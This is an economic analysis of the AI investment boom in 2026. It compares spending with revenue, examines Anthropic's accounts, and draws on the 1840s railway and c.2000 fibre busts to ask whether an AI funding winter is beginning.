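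To break even, the companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over six years. To match the return on their existing businesses, they need $3.8 trillion. The simple method above also happens to give $2.4 trillion, since recovering $1.2 trillion over six years at a 50% margin takes $400 billion in revenue a year.

Next year alone they would need to earn $520–850 billion from AI, roughly three to four and a half times what they earned this year. The economists' claim is demanding, but less extreme than Peck's summary of it, which says that revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade. Tripling ten times would multiply revenue by 59,000.

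Most of the equipment is new and has years left to generate revenue, so the gap of nearly a trillion dollars between investment and revenue isn't a loss. The revenue figure is also uncertain, because companies rarely disclose what they earn from AI and it is hard to tell how much of Google's or Meta's advertising growth comes from better models. However, the calculation assumes that capital won't become much more expensive, and interest rates have been rising.

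Bernstein and Cummings also extend the calculation to 2030. The six companies would invest $5.7 trillion from 2026 onwards and need at least $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years, roughly as much as all their businesses earned in the last ten. This shows that the current plans depend on exceptional growth, but it is less useful as a forecast because the companies would probably cut their plans if revenue fell well short.

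PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their businesses brought in. Every company except Microsoft had to use reserves or raise money to cover the difference.

### Has revenue overtaken depreciation?

Exponential View reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding that AI revenue exceeded the depreciation of AI equipment for the first time in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, hyperscalers and neoclouds had $25 billion in AI revenue and $21 billion in depreciation, according to *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off*. Their revenue was 19% above depreciation, and including model developers and application companies raises that figure to 32%.

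This is compatible with the Stanford estimate because Exponential View used an easier test: whether this quarter's revenue covers this quarter's share of past spending. Companies that pass it must still pay for electricity, staff and research, and provide a return for investors. Exponential View estimates that supporting 2026 depreciation of about $111 billion at a healthy margin requires about $223 billion of revenue. In June, revenue was running at $175 billion a year, about a fifth short.

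Depreciation also lags behind spending. Once everything bought with the $535 billion that companies are spending on AI in 2026 is in use, its depreciation will be about $89 billion a year for six years, much of which isn't yet in the $111 billion. InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026) cites recent revenue growth of about 35% a quarter, which would more than triple revenue in a year and comfortably outpace the new depreciation. If revenue grew by only 50% in a year, it would reach about $260 billion, and revenue and depreciation would be much closer.

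### What counts as AI revenue

Published estimates of AI revenue differ even more than estimates of spending. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The lowest counts what American businesses spent on generative AI, while the highest is a forecast of all AI spending worldwide.

Some totals of AI revenue count the same money more than once. Business Engineer gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor pays about $60 of that to an AI developer such as Anthropic, which pays about $30 to a cloud company. Adding up the three companies' revenue gives about $190, though the customer paid only $100. Exponential View counts only what each company keeps, which in this example is about $40, $30 and $30.

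Its method removes the double counting, but some of the remaining $175 billion doesn't come from customers. Azeem Azhar, founder of Exponential View, explains in The Intangible Economy's *Full Transcript* that the total includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pay cloud companies for training. Developers have paid for much of that training with investors' money. InvestorPlace is therefore wrong to say that the $175 billion reflects only real customer demand.

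The $175 billion figure also leaves out some revenue, including revenue from the extra advertising that AI helps to sell and from AI features in older software. These omissions could be larger than the training payments, so the figure may understate what AI earns, while overstating what customers knowingly pay for it. Mint compares several other methods, which give between $150 billion and $220 billion a year. These estimates agree reasonably well, and all are far below $2.5 trillion.

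DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, asks why customers are paying for AI. Some may already find it useful, while others may be paying to learn how to use later, better models. Revenue from the second group could disappear if those models took too long to arrive, and DeLong doesn't think anybody knows how large that revenue is.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing for a share offering replaces some of these estimates with company accounts. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

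Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $7 billion to a little over $5 billion. Still, four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by more than four.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Another $2 billion came from charges for matching employees' donations, which didn't use any cash. A leading developer can therefore roughly cover its running costs, including research, at its current size. (Its much larger net losses came mostly from an accounting charge that grows when the company becomes more valuable.)

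The danger is that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so if growth stopped now, these payments would take all of it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would let it keep paying for a while.

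Anthropic has to pay $447.5 billion for computing by the end of 2030, or about $105 billion a year. Computing took about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. To keep it at that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, some 2.7 times its current pace. That looks achievable given its record, but many of the payments are due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. In an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amodei said the company could go bankrupt if he planned for tenfold annual growth and it grew only fivefold.

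Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Almost half comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude alongside their own models and keep a fee. Anthropic reports these sales before subtracting its partners' share, while OpenAI reports them after subtracting it (Evans, 2026). If a partner keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI would report $80, so their revenue figures aren't directly comparable.

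Both companies also advertise a "run rate", a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year. Evans explains that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the last 28 days by 13. A run rate fairly describes a fast-growing company's present size, but the company hasn't earned that amount.

### Falling prices and cheaper models

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. Business Engineer reports that the average price of a million tokens dropped from about $17 to $2 in 18 months. GPT-4-level performance cost $30 per million tokens in 2023 and now costs about ten cents. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices and contract discounts.

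AI companies can still earn more revenue after prices fall if use grows enough. Economists measure the response to price changes by price elasticity, the percentage increase in use for each 1% cut in price. Exponential View estimates it at 1.2 to 1.8. The table shows the effect of a 90% price cut, assuming constant elasticity.

| Elasticity | Use afterwards | Revenue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | 0.63 times as much |
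| 1.2 | 16 times as much | 1.6 times as much |
| 1.8 | 63 times as much | 6.3 times as much |

If the elasticity is within Exponential View's range, revenue could keep rising as prices fall. But while prices fell, models also got much better, and customers switched from chatbots to agents. One programming task takes about 3,400 tokens in a chat and about 4.2 million with an agent. Some of the extra use would have happened without any price cut, so the true elasticity may be lower than the estimate, possibly below 1.

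Open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, are a greater threat to developers. Parmy Olson reports in Bloomberg Opinion that these models accounted for more than a third of business token use in a September survey of 200 companies, up from 23% a year earlier. She adds that Microsoft and Meta have cut back their use of Claude to save money.

Azhar is less worried because the companies that have moved most of their work to open models, such as Shopify and Airbnb, are unusually skilled with technology. He compares AI to databases, where free and paid products each get about half the use because many businesses will pay for support and reassurance. The comparison seems plausible for routine business software, but a company that spends millions on tokens has more reason to switch than one that spends a few thousand.

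Cloud companies are better protected from cheap open-weight models than model developers are. Those models need chips too, and cloud companies can rent chips to whoever wins, though probably at a lower margin. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers paying a premium for the best model, and they have to keep training new ones to justify the price. If cheap models ended that premium, cloud companies could still recover much of their investment, but frontier research would lose an important source of funds.

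Competition could waste money even if the market keeps growing. According to Mint, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements argues that companies are using some of their new computing power to take customers from one another. Perhaps a third or more of the investment may never earn a satisfactory return.

### Who uses AI, and how much they pay

About 20% of American firms told the Census Bureau in mid-2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and use had been steady in many sectors for six months. By December the share had reached a quarter, according to Census figures in Fortune. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

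The amount each user pays matters more for revenue. Mint calculates that if a third of firms in the mostly rich OECD countries adopted AI, each would have to spend about $100,000 a year to produce $2.5 trillion in revenue. The payments company Ramp reports that its median customer spent $10.66 per worker on AI in June. At that rate, a firm would need about 780 workers to spend $100,000 a year. Nearly half of British businesses that use AI pay nothing for it.

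Large companies are more committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 73% expected to increase their AI budgets over the next year. None planned a cut. But the survey ran from May to July, so it can't show whether they changed their minds during the autumn.

Most companies do not report higher profits from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Bernstein and Cummings cite a Goldman Sachs review in which 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity in their first-quarter earnings calls, but only 2% quantified AI's effect on earnings. In another study, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over three years.

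National productivity statistics are no more encouraging. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI could still be helping, because nobody can observe what productivity would have been without it. But a large effect would be surprising, because most firms don't use AI and most users don't use it every day.

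The best-known evidence of poor returns is also the weakest. *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited by The Business Times, found that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return after six months. Six months is a short time to change how a company works, and "no measurable return" may only mean that nobody measured it. The 95% also includes organisations that never tried the tools. About 60% had considered specialised AI systems, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use, so the success rate among those that ran a pilot was nearer one in four. The study also predates all 2026 models.

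### Why productivity may come later

Many economists expected a delay. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy. The technology first becomes better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it widely, and national productivity rises only after that.

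The delay arises because firms have to reorganise before they get most of the benefit. In 1900, electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in the United States, and it took another thirty years to reach 80%. Bernstein and Cummings explain that the larger gains came after factories had installed electric motors, once people had learned how to rearrange the factory around them. Firms historically spent $5–10 on new processes, training and data for every $1 of computer hardware, according to Mint. That work takes up staff time long before it produces anything, so productivity can look poor while a firm is making a good investment.

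This explains how AI could be valuable and still have little effect on the statistics. But a technology with little value would look the same in its early years. One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether firms are reorganising, and so far there are only weak signs that they are. American companies' investment in improving their routines, processes and culture has been falling as a share of GDP.

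Exponential View expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because its customers already have computers, internet connections and online payment. AI revenue has grown about three times as fast as internet or cloud computing revenue did at the same age. That makes a thirty-year wait unlikely, though hospitals and banks still have to decide who should check an AI agent's work.

Some of the value of generative AI may never become revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefit from it beyond what they pay. That is a good reason to expect people to keep using it, but this benefit doesn't help fund the build-out.

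Even a ten-year delay would be a serious problem for the hardware's owners. If chips last six years, owners would have to write off and replace every chip bought in 2026 before the main gains arrived. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have other profitable businesses that could support them while they waited. Anthropic and OpenAI do much of the frontier research and have no such businesses, so they would need investors to keep funding them.

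## Can a boom collapse when the technology works?

A long wait for productivity gains is one way to lose money on a useful technology. Another is overshoot, in which suppliers build more capacity than customers will pay for. This happens most easily when capacity takes years to build, because companies order equipment based on current demand and receive it after demand has changed.

Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and suppliers can provide only 60. Four companies each order 20 more units, enough to fill half the shortage. The new data centres open two years later. If demand has grown by 20%, customers want 120 units and suppliers have 140. Prices fall and companies stop ordering new capacity, so the equipment makers are in trouble even though people are using more computing than ever. If demand had grown by 50%, all four companies would have done well.

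### A model of boom and bust

Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti turned this mechanism into equations in *Toward a new AI winter?*. For a single technology, their model has three:

rate of change of x = bz − dx

rate of change of y = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

rate of change of z = αxy − cz

- x is supply, y is unmet demand, and z is investment.
- u is the size of the market, the level at which unmet demand would stop growing if nobody supplied anything.
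- b is how fast investment turns into supply.
- d is how fast supply wears out.
- r is how fast demand grows, or recovers after customers have bought what they want.
- α is how strongly the market responds when supply meets demand. It sets both how fast sales use up demand and how much new investment they attract.
- c is how fast investment fades when there are no new sales.

At the balance point, nothing changes. The supply equation then gives bz = dx, so z = dx/b. The investment equation gives αxy = cz. Putting the value of z into this gives αxy = cdx/b, and dividing both sides by αx leaves

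y = cd/(αb)

With the paper's values (b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05 and α = 0.005), unmet demand balances at 20 in a market of 100. The formula doesn't include the size of the market, so a bigger market supports more supply at the balance point but leaves the same amount of demand unmet.

A balance point is no use if the market never settles there. The table changes α and keeps the other values.

| Market response (α) | Unmet demand at balance | What happens |
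|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100, the whole market | Supply dies out |
| 0.002 | 50 | The market settles |
| 0.005 | 20 | The market settles, but only just |
| 0.01 | 10 | Booms and busts repeat |

When investment responds strongly to sales, cycles appear because supply lags behind investment. Sales attract investment, which keeps adding supply even as customers run out of things they want to buy. By the time investment falls, there is far too much supply. The excess wears out, demand recovers, and the next boom begins. These swings are limited mainly because unmet demand grows more slowly as it approaches the size of the market. When investment responds strongly, unmet demand stays far below that size, so this slowdown hardly reduces the swings.

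The full model links several technologies. Demand for one can enlarge the market for its neighbours, as better chips did for software, and a market never shrinks once it has grown. Since a larger market doesn't move the balance point, growth weakens the brake further. Booms in different technologies also set each other off at irregular intervals, and the cycles become chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged. The chaos eventually ends when demand collapses to zero.

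Roman and Bertolotti did not fit their model to AI spending. They chose the values to illustrate how the model behaves, and their closest comparison with a real boom and bust is a visual one using 6.1 million trades in NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of items such as pictures) between 2017 and 2021. Many people bought NFTs only to resell them, so NFTs are a poor stand-in for a technology that businesses use.

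The model can't predict when an AI winter would happen or how large it would be, because its units of time don't correspond to months or years, and its supply and investment don't correspond to dollars. If the AI market were chaotic, even the right equations would give poor long-range forecasts. The model also leaves out prices and debt. Falling prices normally attract customers, which would soften a bust, while debt would make it worse. History is a better guide to how these factors combine.

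### British railways in the 1840s

Railways clearly worked by the 1840s, and towns were eager for them. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Only about 2,000 miles were open when the rush began. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives figures for how the boom developed.

| Year | Railway investment | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
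|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 8,707 | £2,527 |

Railway investment in 1847 was 7.3% of GDP, more than three times the share that TS Lombard estimates for AI and data centres in the United States in 2026. Share prices had already peaked in July 1845, and by October 1849 they had fallen 64%. Construction continued through most of that decline because an unfinished railway earned nothing, and shareholders preferred a small return to none.

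The railways did attract passengers and freight, and their total revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the capital invested in them nearly tripled. Odlyzko finds that lines cost about 50% more to build than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. Together, these errors would reduce the return on a typical line from an official forecast of 7% to about 2.5%, when government bonds paid about 3% and many investors had hoped for 10%.

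Revenue per mile did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. By then the network was more than three times as long, so the country had gained a great deal of useful transport, but investors who bought at the peak had waited over a decade for demand to catch up.

Engineering did not stop either, though it may have slowed. *Total factor productivity growth on Britain's railways, 1852-1912* (Crafts, Mills and Mulatu, 2005) measures how much the railways produced from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. Growth in this measure slowed between 1850 and 1870 and then held at about 1.1% a year. The slowdown could be a lasting effect of the crash, or the technology could simply have been maturing.

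Investors in the 1840s had good reason to ignore the sceptics, who had been wrong before. A railway mania in the 1830s had also ended in a share-price crash, but its lines became profitable within a few years. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) presents it as a huge speculative boom that rewarded its investors, which shows that such booms don't always end in an overshoot. The recovery also taught investors to treat falling prices as temporary, and they lost heavily in the 1840s as a result. AI investors could draw a similar lesson from the 2024 headlines that wrongly reported the end of scaling. Those headlines were about whether training still worked, so their error is little evidence that data centres will earn a good return.

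### American fibre around 2000

In the late 1990s, dozens of American companies laid optical fibre to carry Internet traffic. They spent about $90 billion in five years on nearly 40 million miles of it, according to Fordahl (2002) of the Associated Press.

Much of the resulting glut came from technical success. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko writes that the technology delivered what unrealistic business plans required. He calculates that the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same four years, engineers increased each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold by sending many colours of light through it at once. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

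Companies planned for Internet traffic to double every three or four months. It was doubling about once a year, which is still very fast. They also applied the supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the Internet used only 10% of its capacity at the end of 1997. Private data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew 10% a year. At these rates, total demand quadruples in four years. Doubling every three months would have multiplied it by about 65,000.

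A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that its use across the rest of the economy will grow as fast as coding agents, one of its fastest-growing uses. Algorithms that need less computation per answer could also create a glut, as better optics did, unless lower prices increase use enough.

The companies had built separately for the same customers. *Beyond the Turmoil*, by Gerena, quotes the economist Shane Greenstein, who described large investments made "in an uncoordinated way". When too few customers appeared, the carriers cut prices to win business from one another. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. Global Crossing, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $22.4 billion in assets, was the largest telecoms failure until then (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

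Not everyone agreed there was a glut. According to Deseret News, only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in mid-2001. But eWeek reported that a consultancy had found 63% of the routes it studied between large cities to be at or near capacity. Both figures could be right, because a carrier can fill the strands it has equipped while many others in the same cable go unused. The consultancy also worked with the carriers, who had an interest in denying a glut, and it seems to have counted a network at 70% of capacity as nearly full.

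Other users later bought the idle fibre cheaply. American universities and research institutes were using it to build their own networks by 2005 (Corbato and Cotter, 2005). Google was hiring someone to negotiate fibre contracts in January 2005, according to Datamation. By April 2006, carriers were putting more of the fibre into service and the glut was shrinking, according to Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006).

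Technical progress continued but slowed. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) reports that the capacity of a single fibre rose tenfold in the previous decade. In the two decades before that, it had risen about a thousandfold, or roughly thirtyfold per decade. Physical limits may explain some of the slowdown, but research budgets had also shrunk.

### What the fibre bust did to research

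Telecoms research after 2000 is the closest of these cases to an AI winter, because its funding fell and stayed down even though the technology worked and traffic kept growing. AT&T's support for research dropped from almost $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Venture capital for telecoms peaked at nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000. Two years later it had fallen to about $560 million a quarter, and it was still near that level in 2006. Noam (2006) writes that capital investment by network companies halved and telecoms research and development "withered".

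The bust was only partly to blame for the decline in research at the former Bell companies. A levy on telephone bills had once paid for Bell Laboratories, but the break-up of the Bell monopoly in 1984 weakened that arrangement. The number of researchers at the former Bell companies had already fallen from about 1,920 in 1997 to 1,570 in 2001. Competition also pushed the laboratories towards short projects that would pay off within a couple of years.

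But the break-up helps to explain why the bust did so much damage. As the National Research Council points out, the burden of funding research had moved from telephone customers, who paid every month, to equipment suppliers, whose income depended on how much their customers were building. Frontier AI research has a similar weakness, so a fall in data-centre spending could lead to cuts in research budgets even if nobody had lost faith in the science.

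### How often do share-price booms end in a crash?

Railways and fibre are famous partly because they went wrong, so they can't show how often booms end badly. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examined every large run-up in an American industry's share prices between 1928 and 2012. A run-up counted if the industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. A five-year test excluded industries that were merely recovering from a slump. A crash was a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

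They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. They then repeated the exercise with other thresholds and with shares from other countries.

| Two-year rise, both in total and above the market | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| All industries at all times | 14% | 24% |

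The 80% figure comes from only 15 run-ups, and many run-ups belonged to the same boom. Four of the 40, for instance, were technology industries in the late 1990s. The link between steep rises and crashes is convincing, since it also appears abroad, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Sales growth did not help predict which American stock run-ups would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. An industry can therefore be a dangerous investment even while its sales are growing. Better warning signs were rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares, accelerating prices, and share prices rising faster at newer companies than at older ones.

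Even a correct warning would have been hard to profit from. Among the run-ups that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Across all 40 run-ups, the average return over the following two years was about zero, because gains in industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. The study does not cover whether research funding fell afterwards.

### Do useful technologies need a bubble?

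The economist Carlota Perez offers a more hopeful account of booms and busts in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution into two periods, installation and deployment. During installation, investors fund new infrastructure and companies, usually far more than early customers can support. A crash follows, and governments and businesses adjust their rules and habits. During deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, using the infrastructure those investors paid for.

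On this view, an AI crash could come before the technology's most productive years. William Nordhaus's work gives the idea some support. He estimated that between 1948 and 2001, American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas, and the rest went to others, mostly consumers. Investors as a group can therefore lose money on a technology that leaves society much better off.

The historians Harford (2025) consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* dispute the idea that bubbles build useful things, though he doesn't mention Perez. William Quinn told him that Britain's speculative boom produced a badly designed railway network that still causes problems. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally, so a bubble wasn't the only way to pay for them. Odlyzko thinks it's debatable whether the railway boom of the 1860s helped society more than it hurt its investors.

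Britain's three railway manias also fit awkwardly into Perez's scheme, which has one crash between installation and deployment. Her two periods describe the long history of railways reasonably well, but an investor in 1837 or 1849 could not have used them to tell which crash was the last. The scheme has the same weakness when applied to AI, and it isn't clear whether AI starts a new revolution or belongs to the computing revolution that she dates from 1971.

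### Two differences from AI

Railway track and optical fibre lasted long enough for demand to grow. Many of the fibres that lay idle in 2001 were useful five years later, and railways built in the 1840s were still carrying passengers when revenue recovered in 1856. AI chips will probably lose most of their value in that time, so a long glut would leave much less for later users to buy cheaply.

Much of the money for AI comes from large companies with other profitable businesses, whereas the fibre upstarts had to repay their debts out of revenue from networks that were mostly empty. An AI bust might therefore cause fewer large bankruptcies than the fibre bust did, at least among the biggest builders. Research budgets could still suffer. AT&T never went bankrupt, but it cut its research spending by more than half.

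## Did the market falls of autumn 2026 begin a winter?

AI-related shares fell steeply in October and November 2026, while AI models kept improving. Some of the companies whose shares fell pay for AI research or own the computers it runs on, so the falls could lead to research cuts like those in telecoms after 2000. By early December there was little sign of such cuts, but lenders had become wary of the weakest companies, and OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money.

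### October to December

The first trouble was in the bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. In June it had borrowed at 9.675% a year. By mid-October the bonds had fallen so far in price that a new buyer would earn 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Investors usually demand that much only when they think they may not get their money back. CoreWeave's shares also fell, until Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said publicly that he was optimistic about the company. Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* attributes the falls partly to general interest rates, which had reached two-decade highs earlier that month.

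The selling spread after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats who had campaigned against new data centres won seats. Investors feared that new rules would slow construction. On 5 November Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% and those of its rival AMD fell 17.3%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Shares in Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2–4%.

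A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a matter unrelated to demand for chips. CoreWeave's shares fell 13.6% on the news, a day after rising more than 27% on good results, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off*. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose by as much as 34% that day, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nobody had learned much about the value of AI in those eleven days, so swings of this size are poor evidence of that value.

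SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, became more cautious. On 10 November it reported a quarterly loss of about $7 billion, including a $3.7 billion charge after it revised its plans to buy power equipment for American data centres. Its finance chief promised a "thorough reassessment", Min Jeong Lee reports in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. In October SoftBank had paid OpenAI the last $10 billion of an earlier commitment. It was discussing investing only hundreds of millions in OpenAI's next funding round, according to a New York Times report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *SoftBank's shrinking OpenAI check signals a shift in AI deal sizing* (2026).

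SoftBank has slowed down but hasn't retreated. *Masayoshi Son gesteht*, a German report on its founder, quotes Son as saying that anyone who talks of a bubble is missing the point. SoftBank also says it won't shrink its very large data-centre project in Ohio.

Anthropic's share offering on 19 November was the largest on record, though it came in the worst week of the sell-off. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each. Trading opened at $111.50, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). *SoftBank Aktie* reports that the price briefly fell to $73.85 on 25 November, 11% below the offering price. The price recovered and closed higher that day, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026).

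The latest drop, on 4 December, had more to do with AI itself. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November. That was roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*, which attributes this to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026) mentions slowing demand from businesses and consumers.

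Anthropic's shares rose 4% the same day. That is more consistent with customers moving to a rival than with a general loss of interest in AI, though one day's trading can't show which happened. Nvidia's fall of almost 8% is even harder to interpret, because the company was also about to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

Three days earlier, Investing News Network had concluded that the year's falls reflected the rising cost of paying for AI more than doubts about demand. That seems right for October and most of November. The OpenAI report gave investors their first good reason that autumn to doubt demand as well, at least for one company's products.

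Published percentages for these weeks use very different starting points:

| Date | What fell | Fall | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | CoreWeave | 15% | Opening price three days earlier |
| 5 November | Nasdaq-100 index | 6.4% | Previous day's close |
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite index | 11.9% | October record |
| 5 November | Nvidia | 2.6% | Start of the year |
| 20 November | Nvidia | 47.5% | October peak |
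| 20 November | S&P 500 index | 11.6% | Record of 6 October |
| 25 November | SoftBank | about 70% | June record |
| 4 December | CoreWeave | about two-thirds | Highest price of the past year |

Nvidia's 2.6% fall looks mild only because its shares had risen so much earlier in the year. About five weeks before, the company was worth a record $5.7 trillion.

### Circular financing

Nvidia's troubles hurt CoreWeave so badly because Nvidia is both its supplier and one of its backers. This is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to the customers who buy its products. A simplified chain, with invented figures, works like this:

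1. A chip supplier invests $2 billion in a neocloud.
2. An AI developer signs a contract to rent the neocloud's computers for $3 billion a year over five years.
3. The neocloud uses that contract to borrow another $8 billion.
4. It spends $7 billion on the supplier's chips and $3 billion on buildings and power.
5. The supplier reports $7 billion in sales, of which $2 billion was originally its own money.

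The neocloud repays its loan in five equal yearly instalments and spends $0.5 billion a year on running costs. The table shows what it has left each year, in billions of dollars.

| Case | Developer pays | Loan payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned, with a 10% loan | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| The loan costs 15% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| The developer pays 20% less | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

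Either setback uses up most or all of the margin. A neocloud in this position stops ordering chips, so the supplier loses sales and its $2 billion stake in the neocloud falls in value. If the supplier has promised to buy any computing that the neocloud can't sell, it has to pay another $0.6 billion a year just as its orders are falling. It may then stop backing other neoclouds, even those whose customers are paying in full.

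The sales in such a chain are real, and everyone in it can make money if the developer's customers pay enough. But the supplier, the neocloud and its lenders all depend on the same developer. If that developer is paying its bills with investors' money, the whole chain depends on the developer's next funding round.

Nvidia promised to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, according to Investing News Network. OpenAI has signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, about 17% of the company's $132.5 billion in orders, by the figures in *CoreWeave Aktie bricht um 13 Prozent ein* (2026).

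The autumn's shocks to AI infrastructure companies came from both a supplier, Nvidia, and a customer, OpenAI. After Huang resigned, investors worried that Nvidia might stop supporting neoclouds' debts, and when he returned, CoreWeave's shares rose 24%, Outlook Business reports. After bad news from OpenAI on 4 December, CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle, which by some estimates has about half of its orders from OpenAI, fell 9.4%. Meta, which builds data centres mainly for its own use, fell 0.3%, according to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026).

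So far the damage has mostly been to share and bond prices. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier, and no large customer is reported to have stopped paying.

SoftBank's borrowing could create a similar problem for OpenAI. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) describes a $10 billion loan whose terms depend on the value of OpenAI's shares. If that value fell far enough, SoftBank might have to repay early or put up more cash, which would leave it less to invest in OpenAI when OpenAI most needed the money.

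In September, SoftBank's debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings by its own adjusted measure, below its normal limit of 25%. If the debt stayed the same, the holdings would have to lose about 36% of their value for the ratio to reach the limit.

### Has money for research fallen?

A winter lasts years, so two bad months could at most be the start of one, if the losses led to cuts in research budgets. Those cuts could come from AI developers, hyperscalers, lenders, venture capitalists, universities or governments.

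The two leading developers were in very different positions by December. Anthropic raised more from its offering than the roughly $70 billion it has to pay under its contracts in the year after September. OpenAI had been seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 10 November it had raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Lee, and it later cut its target to $20 billion. It has also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because of "everything happening with safety".

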